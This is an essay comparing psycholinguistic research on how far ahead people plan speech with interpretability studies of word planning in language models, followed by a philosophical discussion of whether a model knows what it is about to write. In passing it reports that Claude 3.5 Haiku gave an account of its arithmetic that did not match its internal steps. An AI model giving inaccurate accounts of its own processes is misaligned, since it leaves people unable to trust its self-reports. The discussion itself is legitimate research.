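This matches Garrett's conclusion, but the second noun was printed on the screen, so participants could have begun to process it just by reading it. The experiment may therefore overstate how early people select a word they have to find for themselves.

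### Timing the start of a sentence

In a 1981 experiment by Levelt and Ben Maassen, people describing moving shapes seem to have prepared only the first phrase or clause of a sentence before they started speaking. They took longer to start "The circle and the square move up" than "The circle moves up and the square moves up", although the second sentence is longer. If they had prepared whole sentences, a longer or harder sentence should have taken longer to start.

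*Planning ahead* (Konopka, 2012) describes a similar experiment by Smith and Wheeldon (1999), in which participants described two or three moving pictures. They took longer to start speaking when the sentence began with two nouns instead of one, when it had two clauses instead of one, and when the second clause was longer. Smith and Wheeldon concluded that speakers prepare all the parts of the first clause and do some rough planning of the second. Other studies found that speakers plan much less in advance. In one, the time speakers took to start saying "The clock and the television are above the needle" depended only on how easy the first object was to name.

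Ferreira and Swets (2002), in *How Incremental Is Language Production*, designed a task that makes it easy to plan while talking. Participants added pairs of two-digit numbers, such as 21 and 22. One group said only the sum, another said "Forty-three is the answer", and a third said "The answer is forty-three". The third group could have said "The answer is" while still working out the sum.

On addition problems that involved no carrying, all three groups took about 2.3 seconds to start speaking. A harder tens column delayed the start by about 200 milliseconds, and a harder ones column by about 270. The delays were the same in all three groups, so even people who began with "The answer is" had worked out both digits before they spoke.

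In a second experiment, a shrinking bar on the screen gave participants two to four seconds before a loud beep, and everyone answered in the form "The answer is". Participants started speaking after 634 milliseconds on the same problems and were still right 96% of the time. A harder ones column delayed the start by only 26 milliseconds, and a harder tens column did not delay it at all. They did much of the calculation while speaking. The words "the answer is" took about 750 milliseconds, up from about 460 in the first experiment, and took longer when either column was hard. Hesitations such as "um" were rare, but 19 of the 21 came immediately after "is".

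Ferreira and Swets concluded that speakers can choose how far ahead to plan. The deadline may not be the only reason the planning span changed between experiments. In the first, the numbers disappeared as soon as the participant spoke, which made it harder to calculate while talking, but in the second they stayed on the screen. Still, the same kind of speakers, using the same kind of sentences and sums, planned further ahead in one experiment than in the other.

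### Why the span varies

According to Konopka, starting to speak early gets the message across sooner but increases hesitations and some kinds of error. Planning further ahead makes speech more fluent, but the listener has to wait and the speaker has to hold more in memory. A deadline favours an early start. How far ahead speakers plan can also change when they have a second task, and it differs between people with different memory capacities.

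How far ahead speakers plan also depends on their instructions. In a Dutch study by Wheeldon and Aditi Lahiri, participants answered questions such as "What do you seek?" with a full sentence. Their start times depended only on the first word group when they answered as quickly as possible, but on the whole sentence when they prepared carefully.

Speakers can plan further ahead when they have just used the same sentence structure. Konopka had people describe pictures in sentences that began with two objects, such as an axe and a saw. When the objects were related in meaning, participants sometimes started more slowly, which showed that they were already processing the second noun. This happened only when they had just used the same structure and the first noun was a common word. Having the structure ready seems to have let them plan one word further ahead.

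The language also matters. French speakers say the equivalent of "twenty-five", while Dutch speakers say "five and twenty". In an experiment by Marc Brysbaert and colleagues, which motivated Ferreira and Swets, French speakers were 56 milliseconds faster to answer 21 + 4 than 4 + 21, and Dutch speakers were 51 milliseconds faster with the reverse order. The difference disappeared when both groups typed their answers. Grammar can also require a speaker to look ahead. The Greek phrase for "the soldier's courage" begins with an article that must match the gender of the last word, "courage", so a speaker needs to know at least that gender before starting the phrase, much as a model needs some information about "accountant" before it can write "an".

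Given results like these, *A Cross-Linguistic Study of Individual Differences in Speech Planning* suggests that speakers may have no fixed unit of planning. But they may plan meaning further ahead than words. In *Scope of Message Planning*, Konopka (2025) had people describe scenes such as a tailor cutting a dress. Half the pictures included a second object of the same kind, so speakers had to say which one they meant, as in "the long dress". She concluded from their eye movements and how soon they began speaking that speakers plan much of the message, including some of the detail that identifies the object, before they begin to build the sentence.

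### Recording a word before it is spoken

Electrodes in the brain can show what a speaker has prepared before they say it. In *Single-neuronal elements of speech production in humans*, Khanna, Muñoz and colleagues (2024) recorded 272 neurons in a part of the left prefrontal cortex that helps plan words. The five participants were awake during brain surgery and produced 4,263 words in a task that required them to come up with the words, not just repeat what they had heard.

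Khanna and colleagues found that the activity of 127 neurons in the half second before a participant said a word depended on which sounds the word contained. A decoder trained on some of the words could predict the sounds in others with a score of 0.75, where 1 is perfect and chance was 0.48. They then ruled out some simple explanations, as researchers do for probes of language models. The decoder still scored 0.72 when they left out words that followed a word with the same sound, so it was not relying only on the previous word. In three participants who also listened to words, the neurons that responded to heard sounds were mostly different ones, and their activity did not predict the sounds the participants were about to say.

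These recordings cover a single word and half a second. In *Premotor cortex uses a compositional neural geometry to plan words*, Krasa, Kunz and colleagues (2026) looked for longer plans in two people whose speech was impaired by amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). Both already had electrodes in brain areas that control speech, for a clinical trial. They heard a nonsense word such as "kahnahsh", waited for a signal and then tried to say it. During the wait, the researchers could decode all three consonants from activity in two areas at the front of the brain. When participants prepared more than one word, the activity mostly reflected the first.

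Krasa and colleagues found that they could approximate the activity $y$ for a whole word by adding up a contribution from each consonant:

$$y = \beta_1(p_1) + \beta_2(p_2) + \beta_3(p_3)$$

Here $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ are the consonants in order, and $\beta_i(p)$ is the pattern of activity for consonant $p$ in position $i$. Four consonants in three positions make 64 possible words, but this code needs only 12 patterns. In the area it fitted best, the sum explained 57% of the variation in average activity between words, but only 13% on single attempts. Lindsey and colleagues had doubted that Claude 3.5 Haiku could represent complex plans with a separate feature for each one. Adding up reusable patterns is one way to represent many plans with fewer features.

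The participants had just heard the word, however, so the activity during the wait could be partly a memory of its sound. Krasa and colleagues found that the patterns for each sound were similar while participants listened, waited and tried to speak, which fits either a memory of the word or a plan to say it. Similarly, the rhyme sound in a model's hidden state at a line break could be partly left over from the line it just read, rather than a plan for the next rhyme.

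### What speakers know about the words to come

People can usually report what they want to convey before they speak, but not which word they retrieved first or when its sounds became available. Psychologists had to infer these details from slips of the tongue, how long speakers take to start talking, and recordings.

People notice some of the steps if these take effort. After the second sums experiment, participants told Ferreira and Swets that problems such as 4 + 75 were confusing because they sometimes started to add the 4 to the tens. Their answers were consistent with this, as they were right 97.3% of the time with the one-digit number on the left and 98.4% with it on the right. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it adds, by contrast, did not match its internal steps at all. But people can follow their mental arithmetic because it is slow, and they probably can't follow how they choose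 words at two or three a second.

People may start speaking before even their message is complete. *Accessing words in speech production* (Levelt, 1992) opens with a remark by the German writer Heinrich von Kleist, who believed that many great speakers did not yet know what they would say when they opened their mouths.

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the American psychologist William James asked what it is like to intend to say something before saying it. He thought the intention was quite definite but contained hardly any images of words or things. When the words arrive, he wrote, the intention "welcomes them successively and calls them right if they agree with it". On this view, speakers can know what they are going to say without yet knowing the words.

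James was describing his own experience, but research on the tip-of-the-tongue state supports part of his account. People in this state are sure they know a word but can't produce it. It happens mostly with names and uncommon words, such as "palindrome". An Italian speaker who can't find the word for "pen" will usually know it is feminine. Some people also know the first sound or the number of syllables. Hearing some of the word's sounds helps a lot, but more information about its meaning helps little or not at all.

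This is good evidence for Levelt's two steps, because the speaker has selected a word but cannot retrieve its sounds. It also shows that people can know something about a specific word before they can say it. In fluent speech, the sounds normally follow too quickly for the speaker to notice the gap.

### Catching a slip before it comes out

People also correct words they have barely begun. *Self-, other-, and joint monitoring using forward models* discusses a speaker who was describing a route through a network of coloured dots and said "to the ye- to the orange node", cutting off "yellow". Levelt explained such corrections by proposing that speakers both listen to what they say aloud and check the sounds of words they have prepared but not yet said. He thought they make the second check with the same system they use to understand other people. On this account, the speaker prepared "yellow",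 understood it and noticed that the dot was orange.

Michael Motley and colleagues found signs that people can catch a slip before saying any of it. They had participants read pairs of words that made them likely to swap the first consonants of the next pair. Swapping them in "tool kits" produces a rude phrase, which some participants said. Those who avoided it showed a stronger skin response, a sign of emotional arousal. Presumably they had prepared the rude phrase and something stopped it.

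A skin response doesn't show that the participants knew about the phrase. Levelt connected monitoring with consciousness, writing that "self-corrections are hardly ever made without a touch of awareness". Roelofs (2020) quotes this in *Self-Monitoring in Speaking*, a defence of Levelt's account. A reply, *A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor*, argues that the speech production system also needs its own monitor, because monitoring regulates speech as well as detecting errors.

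If Levelt and Roelofs are right, a speaker learns about a coming word by hearing it in their head, much as they would by hearing it aloud. That would make it less clear that speakers know their coming words without observing them. A monitor within the production system could correct a word without the speaker becoming aware of it.

### People and language models compared

A human speaker commits to a message first and can leave the wording open. Someone who has decided to mention a piece of furniture may not yet have chosen between "couch" and "sofa". The best evidence of planning in language models concerns particular words, such as "rabbit" or "accountant", and there is less evidence that models commit to a message. When Pochinkov and colleagues read the hidden states before a paragraph, they mostly recovered its subject, which a reader might have guessed. But researchers have mostly tested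 models on tasks that depend on a particular word, and human poets also have to settle on a rhyme.

People also seem to settle the form of an article later than models can. The linguist Victoria Fromkin recorded a speaker who meant to say "a current argument" but said "an arrent curgument". "An" suits "arrent" but not "current", so the speaker must have chosen the article's form after the sounds were swapped. A model can't change "a" after writing it, even if the next word needs "an".

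Decoding has worked in both people and models, but the causal evidence for planned words is better in models. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers replaced the planned word and the line changed. Khanna and colleagues and Krasa and colleagues recorded neurons but did not change their activity to see whether the speaker would say a different word. Most experiments on human planning change what the speaker sees, hears or has to do. Animal studies have shown that activity before a movement helps to cause it, and the same probably holds for speech. The time a speaker takes to start talking has no close equivalent in language models, because each forward pass runs through the same layers whether or not the model is planning.

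People can check a word before saying it. In ordinary decoding, a model can write a correction after a wrong token but can't take the token back. Something like an inner check may still happen before a model writes a token, as when Haiku started a new line when "aluminum" would not fit. Like the skin response in Motley's participants, this shows that a system can react to an unsuitable word before producing it, but not that the system is aware of its reaction. The check in speculative decoding doesn't compare a word with an intended message.

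People can also hold back a word that they have ready. *The interplay between selective and nonselective inhibition during single word production* gives the everyday examples of suppressing an inappropriate thought and stopping because someone else is about to speak. Afterwards, the speaker can often still say what the word was, so knowing the word doesn't depend on having said it or on still being about to say it.

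The closest result in a language model is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had "orange" in its J-space while it copied an unrelated sentence. But the model was following an instruction to think about citrus fruits, and had not planned to write "orange" and then decided against it. Most people can stick to a secret word in hangman without private notes, but the models that Baldelli and colleagues tested did not do so reliably.

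## Could a planning state be knowledge without observation?

The claim that a planning state gives a language model knowledge of its next words, and does not only cause them, rests on an argument in four steps:

1. At the line break, the model has a state that represents "rabbit", a word it has not yet written.
2. This state helps cause the model to write "rabbit", and the model does not get it by reading the word.
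3. The model can use the state to report the word in advance or to reject a wrong one.
4. A system that meets these conditions knows what it is about to write without observing it.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* comes close to this conclusion when it describes some models as able to recall their prior intentions. The first two steps have good experimental support in a few large models. The third has much less support, and the fourth is a philosophical claim that experiments alone can't settle.

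### How strong is each step?

Claude 3.5 Haiku's "rabbit" feature represents only a word, not the claim that the line will end in that word, and only a claim can be true or false. The feature may still work as a plan, though. A shopping list with "butter" on it doesn't include the claim that anyone will buy butter, but it is a plan because a shopper uses it to decide what to buy.

The second step needs more than a causal connection. The entry on intention in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who intends to shake as a signal to a confederate. The intention makes them so nervous that they shake, but they do not shake intentionally. A "rabbit" state might cause the word "rabbit" by a similar accident, for example by filling the line with words about animals until "rabbit" was the most likely ending. Lindsey and colleagues' check, which held the middle of the line fixed,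 counts against this.

The model can't know "rabbit" by reading it, because the word hasn't been written yet. But Anscombe's kind of knowledge also excludes inference. A network computes "rabbit" from the text of the first line, and one could call that an inference from evidence. Poets also work out their rhymes, though, and working out which word to write is different from inferring from evidence which word one will write. It is hard to say which a model does, because it learned to write by learning to predict.

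The third step has the least support, because no published experiment appears to have asked a model for a rhyme it had planned but not yet written. Even a correct answer could come from a mere tendency to output the word.

Even if the first three steps hold, the conclusion doesn't necessarily follow. The philosopher Gilbert Harman described a pessimist who trips partly because they think they will trip. The thought represents a coming event and helps cause it, and the pessimist could report it in advance. The entry on action in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy denies that this is knowledge, since a thought that makes itself true may still be unjustified. Some philosophers suggest that skill distinguishes an ordinary intention from the pessimist's thought. A person who knows how to cross a room, for example, has good grounds for thinking they will get across.

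Researchers can look for skill in a model. When Lindsey and colleagues supplied an ending, Haiku usually reached it, and in their published examples the earlier words suited it. A person can trip without making any such adjustment. These results are some evidence that the planning state works through an ability to write towards a goal, although Haiku did not choose these endings itself.

### Does the knowledge belong to the model or to a part of it?

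In 1969 the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished explanations of what a person does from explanations of what happens in their brain and nerves. "She pulled her hand off the hot stove because it hurt" explains an action at the personal level. An account of the nerve signals that moved her arm is subpersonal, and knowledge that the stove is hot belongs to her, not to her nerves. One could similarly object that the representation of "rabbit" is a state of some part of the network, and that the model itself knows nothing about it.

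In 1978, the philosopher Stephen Stich proposed that two features distinguish beliefs from the states of a person's subsystems. People can normally become aware of their beliefs, and beliefs combine freely with each other to produce new ones. His example was the grammatical rules that a speaker's brain uses. Suppose the brain uses a certain rule, and the speaker believes that if this rule is correct, the linguist Noam Chomsky is wrong. The speaker will not conclude that Chomsky is wrong, because the rule is not available to their reasoning.

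The objection doesn't apply equally to every planning state, because a word in a model's J-space is available for both report and reasoning. But *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a model that still wrote fluently when researchers suppressed its J-space, although it struggled with more complex reasoning. So much text can come from states that are subpersonal by Stich's standard. A planned rhyme such as "fight" in the soldier couplet is a better candidate for knowledge because it appeared in the J-space.

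Stich's second mark suggests a test. An experimenter could tell a model to begin the second line with a dash if the line will end with an animal's name, then replace the planned word "rabbit" with "habit" at the line break. If the dash disappeared, the planned word would have combined with an instruction unrelated to rhyming, as a belief would. The instruction might itself cause the model to plan, so a positive result would show only that such a plan can be available to the rest of the system.

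Some philosophers accept a less demanding kind of intention. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) considers whether models could intend, in an "implicit, sub-personal way", to use words as their linguistic community does. It leaves the question open but warns against holding models to a higher standard than children, who can refer to things without a clear idea of their linguistic community. This may be a reasonable standard for reference, but it doesn't help the argument here, because a child can use a word correctly without knowing what they are about to say.

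It is also unclear whose plan the state represents. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that a model can infer the intentions of a text's likely author, and that these representations shape its output much as intentions shape a person's speech. On this view, the "rabbit" state could represent the imagined poet's aim without the model sharing it, just as a novelist can know that a character is about to lie without intending to lie.

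Later training may bring the plan and the report closer together. Gurnee and colleagues found that it gives the J-space what they call the Assistant's "point of view". For example, concern about safety appears while the model is still reading the user's message. If a trained chatbot's planning state represents the assistant's intentions, and the assistant is also the one answering questions, then the plan and the report at least belong to the same character. Nobody has tested whether training changes a planned rhyme in this way.

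### Can the model say what it is doing, and why?

Anscombe held that people know their actions under particular descriptions. In one of her examples, a man moves his arms up and down to operate a pump, and he operates the pump to bring water to a house. The water is poisoned, so he is also killing the people inside. Each answer to "Why?" gives a wider description of the same action. If the man honestly said he hadn't been aware he was pumping water, then he wasn't pumping water intentionally, even if he was moving his arms on purpose.

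A planning state for "rabbit" contains much less. In the carrot couplet, writing "like" is a step towards writing "rabbit", which completes a rhyme, which finishes a poem that a user asked for. Haiku might be able to say that it is writing a couplet without being able to say that it is heading for "rabbit". Donald Davidson's version of the requirement allows for this, since he held that agents have to know what they are doing under at least one description, but not under every description that makes the action intentional. A model could meet that condition for the poem without any access to its planning state.

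A model might also answer Anscombe's question incorrectly. The attribution graph shows "rabbit" promoting comparisons at the point where Haiku wrote "like", so the correct answer to "Why did you write 'like'?" is that the line was going to end in "rabbit". But Haiku might give a good literary reason that had nothing to do with how it chose the word, just as it explained its addition by a method it hadn't used. To test this, an experimenter could stop the line after "like", ask the model why it wrote that word, and check whether the answer depends on the state at the line break.

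People are often wrong about why they chose a word too, so a false explanation wouldn't show that the model had no plan. Anscombe also doesn't require people to explain how each muscle moves. But the process that leads the model to write "like" may be unrelated to the process that produces its explanation. In Anscombe's example, by contrast, the man's understanding that he is pumping water is part of what makes him keep pumping.

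Philosophers also disagree about whether a model's output has the meaning these descriptions need. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that models can't plausibly have those intentions. If this is right, Haiku cannot be comparing anyone's hunger to a rabbit's, and at most it could know which string of tokens comes next.

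*Artificial Artists and their Intentions*, by the philosopher Iwan Williams and five colleagues, reaches a very different conclusion. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, the paper distinguishes three kinds of intention that philosophers have thought necessary for authorship, and finds evidence that all three may arise in at least some generative models. These papers concern meaning and art and don't directly address what a model knows about its next word, but they are relevant because a model must have intentions to know them.

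### Is attention a kind of inner observation?

To report a planned word, a model has to use attention to bring information from the line break to the position where it writes its answer. One could describe this as the model looking at its own earlier state, in which case its knowledge would rest on observation, though directed inwards.

If moving information from one place to another counted as observation, however, people would have no knowledge without observation either. The standard example, which *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge ‘without Observation’* traces to Wittgenstein, is a person's knowledge of how their limbs are arranged. Nerves carry signals from the joints and muscles to the brain, but a person who knows that their knee is bent doesn't usually infer this from a particular sensation.

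Whether a planning state counts as knowledge without observation therefore depends on how the network uses the information. The "rabbit" state that would have ended the line might instead feed directly into the answer. Alternatively, the network might first register that it has a state representing "rabbit" and then conclude that its line will end that way, which looks much more like observation.

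This makes it hard to use introspection experiments as evidence for knowledge without observation in Anscombe's sense. Lindsey's strictest criterion requires a model to register its own state before reporting it. Signs that the model had done so would make its report better evidence of introspection, but they would also make the report look more like the result of observing an inner state. Without those signs, the report might only be a reflex.

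An Anscombean can reject this choice. Someone who answers "Opening the window" is expressing an intention, not detecting one and then describing it. This view would predict a direct path from the planning state to the report. The report would still have to be more than an impulse to produce one word, but the model could show that it is by using the word flexibly. For example, it could say whether its upcoming rhyme is an animal or give the rhyme's first letter, as Sonnet 4.5 did for the length of a line.

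The prefill results look more like observation. G. and Lindsey found that Llama 3.1 70B seems to compare a reply with the earlier request only when it has to judge whether the reply was its own. This is closer to checking a record than to expressing an intention. But the judgment concerns a word that has already appeared, and people sometimes have to reconstruct what they meant by an earlier remark, even if they knew it at the time.

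### A forecast or an intention?

Anscombe began *Intention* with two sentences that have the same grammar, "I am going to be sick" and "I am going to take a walk". The first is usually a prediction and the second usually expresses an intention. She thought a theory needed more than an intuitive sense of this difference. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her test is whether the question "Why?", in the sense that asks for a reason for acting, applies to the statement. Someone who is going for a walk can say what the walk is for, while someone who is going to be sick may mention bad oysters, which are a cause of being sick and not a reason for it.

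Rhyme makes this test hard to apply. If a model says that its line will end in "rabbit" and someone asks why, it can answer that "rabbit" rhymes with "grab it" and fits the earlier mention of a carrot. These are good reasons for choosing the word and also good evidence for a reader trying to guess it, so the answer would be the same whether the model was announcing a plan or predicting a text.

Williams has done the most detailed philosophical work on whether the "rabbit" feature resembles an intention. In a 2026 interview on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, he describes comparing it with five properties philosophers associate with intentions: they direct behaviour instead of describing the world, can concern the near or distant future, can be more or less abstract, commit a person to one course of action, and constrain other plans.

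Williams finds the evidence for planning fairly strong, because the "rabbit" feature influences both the last word and the words that lead up to it. He finds the evidence for commitment weakest, because "rabbit" and "habit" were active together and both seemed to influence the line. A person may want to visit both Denmark and Thailand, but wouldn't normally intend to spend the same week in each. Williams suggests that the features bias the model towards an outcome without committing it to one, possibly because its architecture keeps many features active at once. He allows that researchers may still find another state that does commit the model.

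The philosophy of intention offers a reply to this. Michael Bratman, whose account of commitment Williams draws on, accepts that it can be rational to try for two incompatible things in the hope of achieving one. He says that the person "endeavours" to do each, rather than intending both. Other philosophers describe such cases as partial intentions. The model might have partial intentions towards both endings at the line break, and something closer to a commitment to one as the words in between rule out the other. By the time Haiku has written "His hunger was like a starving", "habit" is no longer a sensible ending.

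Williams also raises a question about how the state came to exist. In pretraining, the network predicts text that people wrote, so a state that anticipates a rhyme may have developed because it helped with prediction. If later training scores the model's own writing, the same state may persist because it helps to produce good lines. On some theories, a state needs this kind of history to have the function of directing behaviour, just as a heart has the function of pumping blood partly because pumping blood helped its owner's ancestors survive. The same state could then be a forecast in a base model and something more like an intention in a chatbot.

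Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, rejects the comparison altogether. Keshet argues that moral responsibility requires commitments and actions that an agent attributes to itself, and that a model's operation is fully characterized by probabilistic mappings from inputs to outputs learned from data. But two models could have the same probabilities and different internal states, so a description of the mapping alone leaves out whether a model forms a state for "rabbit" before it writes the line. Keshet's conclusion about responsibility might still be right, since having a planning state is not the same as taking responsibility for a word.

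Random sampling is a problem for the claim that a model knows its next line, because the network cannot determine which token comes up. People can face similar uncertainty about their own actions. Davidson described someone pressing hard on a page to make ten carbon copies without being confident that all ten are coming out. He argued that if they do, the person made ten copies intentionally. Other philosophers reply that a person can know they are doing something they never finish, such as crossing a street. A model could similarly know that it is writing towards "rabbit" even though a sampled word may send the line elsewhere.

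### When the list and the basket differ

Anscombe's shopping list gives a clearer way to separate forecasts from intentions. A shopper buys things from a list while a detective follows him and records what he buys. If the detective's list doesn't match the basket, his record is wrong, but if the shopper's list doesn't match, he has made a mistake in his shopping. Philosophers usually explain this as a difference in direction of fit, and Frost (2012) develops it into a wider theory of intentional action. Applying the distinction to a model means examining what happens when its planning state and its text differ.

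The steering experiments do not produce such a disagreement, because the text matches the altered state. When Lindsey and colleagues strengthened "green" at the line break, Haiku ended its line in "green", as if someone had rewritten the shopping list before the shopper left home. This shows that the state is more than a record, because changing a detective's notes would not change what is in the basket. But the thought of Harman's pessimist also influences events, so influence alone does not make the state an intention.

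The new line also failed to rhyme, so it didn't serve the purpose of the poem. A shopper who knew a list was for baking a cake would probably question soap if someone added it, but Haiku ended its line in "green". The planned word seems to have guided the line without an effective check on whether it rhymed, though the steering may have been strong enough to override one.

A better test would change the text and leave the planning state alone. Hanna and Ameisen's experiment with articles comes close. When Qwen3 models had to continue from the wrong article, they usually gave up the intended noun, much as a detective recording a shopper's purchases corrects his list to match the basket. But a shopper who has already paid for margarine instead of butter may also change the recipe. Models can't delete a token, so adapting the rest of the sentence may be the best way to continue, whether or not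 the original noun was a plan.

An unprompted correction would be stronger evidence. An experimenter could force the model to output "habit" where its state favoured "rabbit", see whether it comments on the mistake, and then test whether it still does so after weakening the "rabbit" state.

In the prefill experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 disowned "bread", which is a correction of a kind. But a detective who knew the shopper's habits might also say the bread got into the basket by accident.

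When Lindsey injected "bread" before the prefilled word, the model more often accepted the word as intended. This is like adding "bread" to a shopping list after the shopping is done, and the shopper then reading the list and agreeing that they meant to buy it. Relying on the list afterward doesn't show that the shopper lacked direct knowledge while shopping, and the experiment likewise leaves open what a model knows while it is writing.

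### How the answer depends on the theory

On Anscombe's account, the planning state would have to do more than precede and cause the word. A person's understanding of an action, including how its steps serve the goal, partly determines what the action is. The causal path from rhyme sounds to "rabbit" to "like" is ordered in roughly this way, but the evidence doesn't show that the model understands the order or would answer "Why?" on the basis of it. An Anscombean should therefore not yet accept that Haiku knows what it is about to write.

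Campbell, in *An Epistemology for Practical Knowledge*, builds on Anscombe by suggesting that practical knowledge involves intention in the way that ordinary knowledge involves belief. The model would then not need a separate belief that its line will end in "rabbit", but it would still need an intention, so Williams's doubts about commitment would remain. The other application of Anscombe to AI, Zhang and Varshney's *Conceptualizing Agency*, examines how AI tools complicate users' own intentional actions and their ability to give reasons for them. Someone who asks Haiku for a couplet knows that they are getting a poem written, but doesn't know that it will end in "rabbit".

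David Velleman's theory looks more favourable to models. He holds that people have a deep desire to know themselves, and that an intention is a belief that brings about its own truth. Someone who thinks "I will go to the store in virtue of this thought" then has a motive to go, because going will make the thought true. The content of such a belief $b$ about writing a word $w$ differs from the content of the planning state $s$ that researchers have found:

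$$\text{content}(b) = \text{“I will write } w \text{ because of } b\text{”}, \qquad \text{content}(s) = w$$

The belief refers to the writer and to itself, but the known features represent only the word. A J-space might be able to represent the writer and the belief as well, but nobody has found a state that does this for a rhyme.

Language models resemble Velleman's agents in that their predictions lead to the text they predict. *A case for LLMs as self predictors*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that models try to minimize their prediction error, and that we can interpret their outputs as actions that close a loop between prediction and environment. But pretraining doesn't create an obvious counterpart to a desire for self-knowledge, because it never rewards a model for making its own text match a prediction.

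Velleman's critics ask why someone who discovers that they aren't doing what they intended should change their behaviour instead of giving up the belief that they are doing it, since either would give them accurate self-knowledge. Velleman answers by distinguishing directive thinking, which aims to make something true, from receptive thinking, which aims to find out what is true. Qwen3's behaviour after a wrong article looks more receptive, while Haiku's writing towards "rabbit" looks more directive. A theory like Velleman's might therefore give different answers for different stages of the same sentence. A defender of the theory would also have to explain why a plan that the model drops so easily counts as an intention.

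On Sarah Paul's account, people have special knowledge of their intentions and usually carry them out, so they can infer what they are doing and what they will do. The inference is quick and unconscious, which is why the knowledge seems immediate. Paul therefore rejects Anscombe's claim that the knowledge is non-inferential, but her account is the easiest of the three to test on a model.

Paul's account would require the model to know its plan and carry it out reliably. If the model identified its planned ending correctly 80% of the time and reached it 90% of the time, and the two were independent, it would correctly name and then write the planned word 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the time. Researchers could measure both rates. Asking a model for its rhyme before it writes the line would test the first, provided that altering the planning state also altered the answer.

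Critics object that Paul's account leaves people with an alienated kind of knowledge, as if they were watching their own intentions from outside. That may be a good objection to a theory about people, but it is a weaker reason to reject the theory for language models, which may have exactly this kind of knowledge. However, Paul's account also assumes that an agent has a special way of knowing its intentions, and there is little evidence so far that models do.

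Peter Carruthers goes further than Paul. He argues that people know their own actions through the same processes they use to understand others, and know their own better only because they have more information. If he is right, a model that guessed "rabbit" from the first line, as any reader could, might know its next line much as a person does. The guess would need no special access to the planning state and would not be knowledge without observation.
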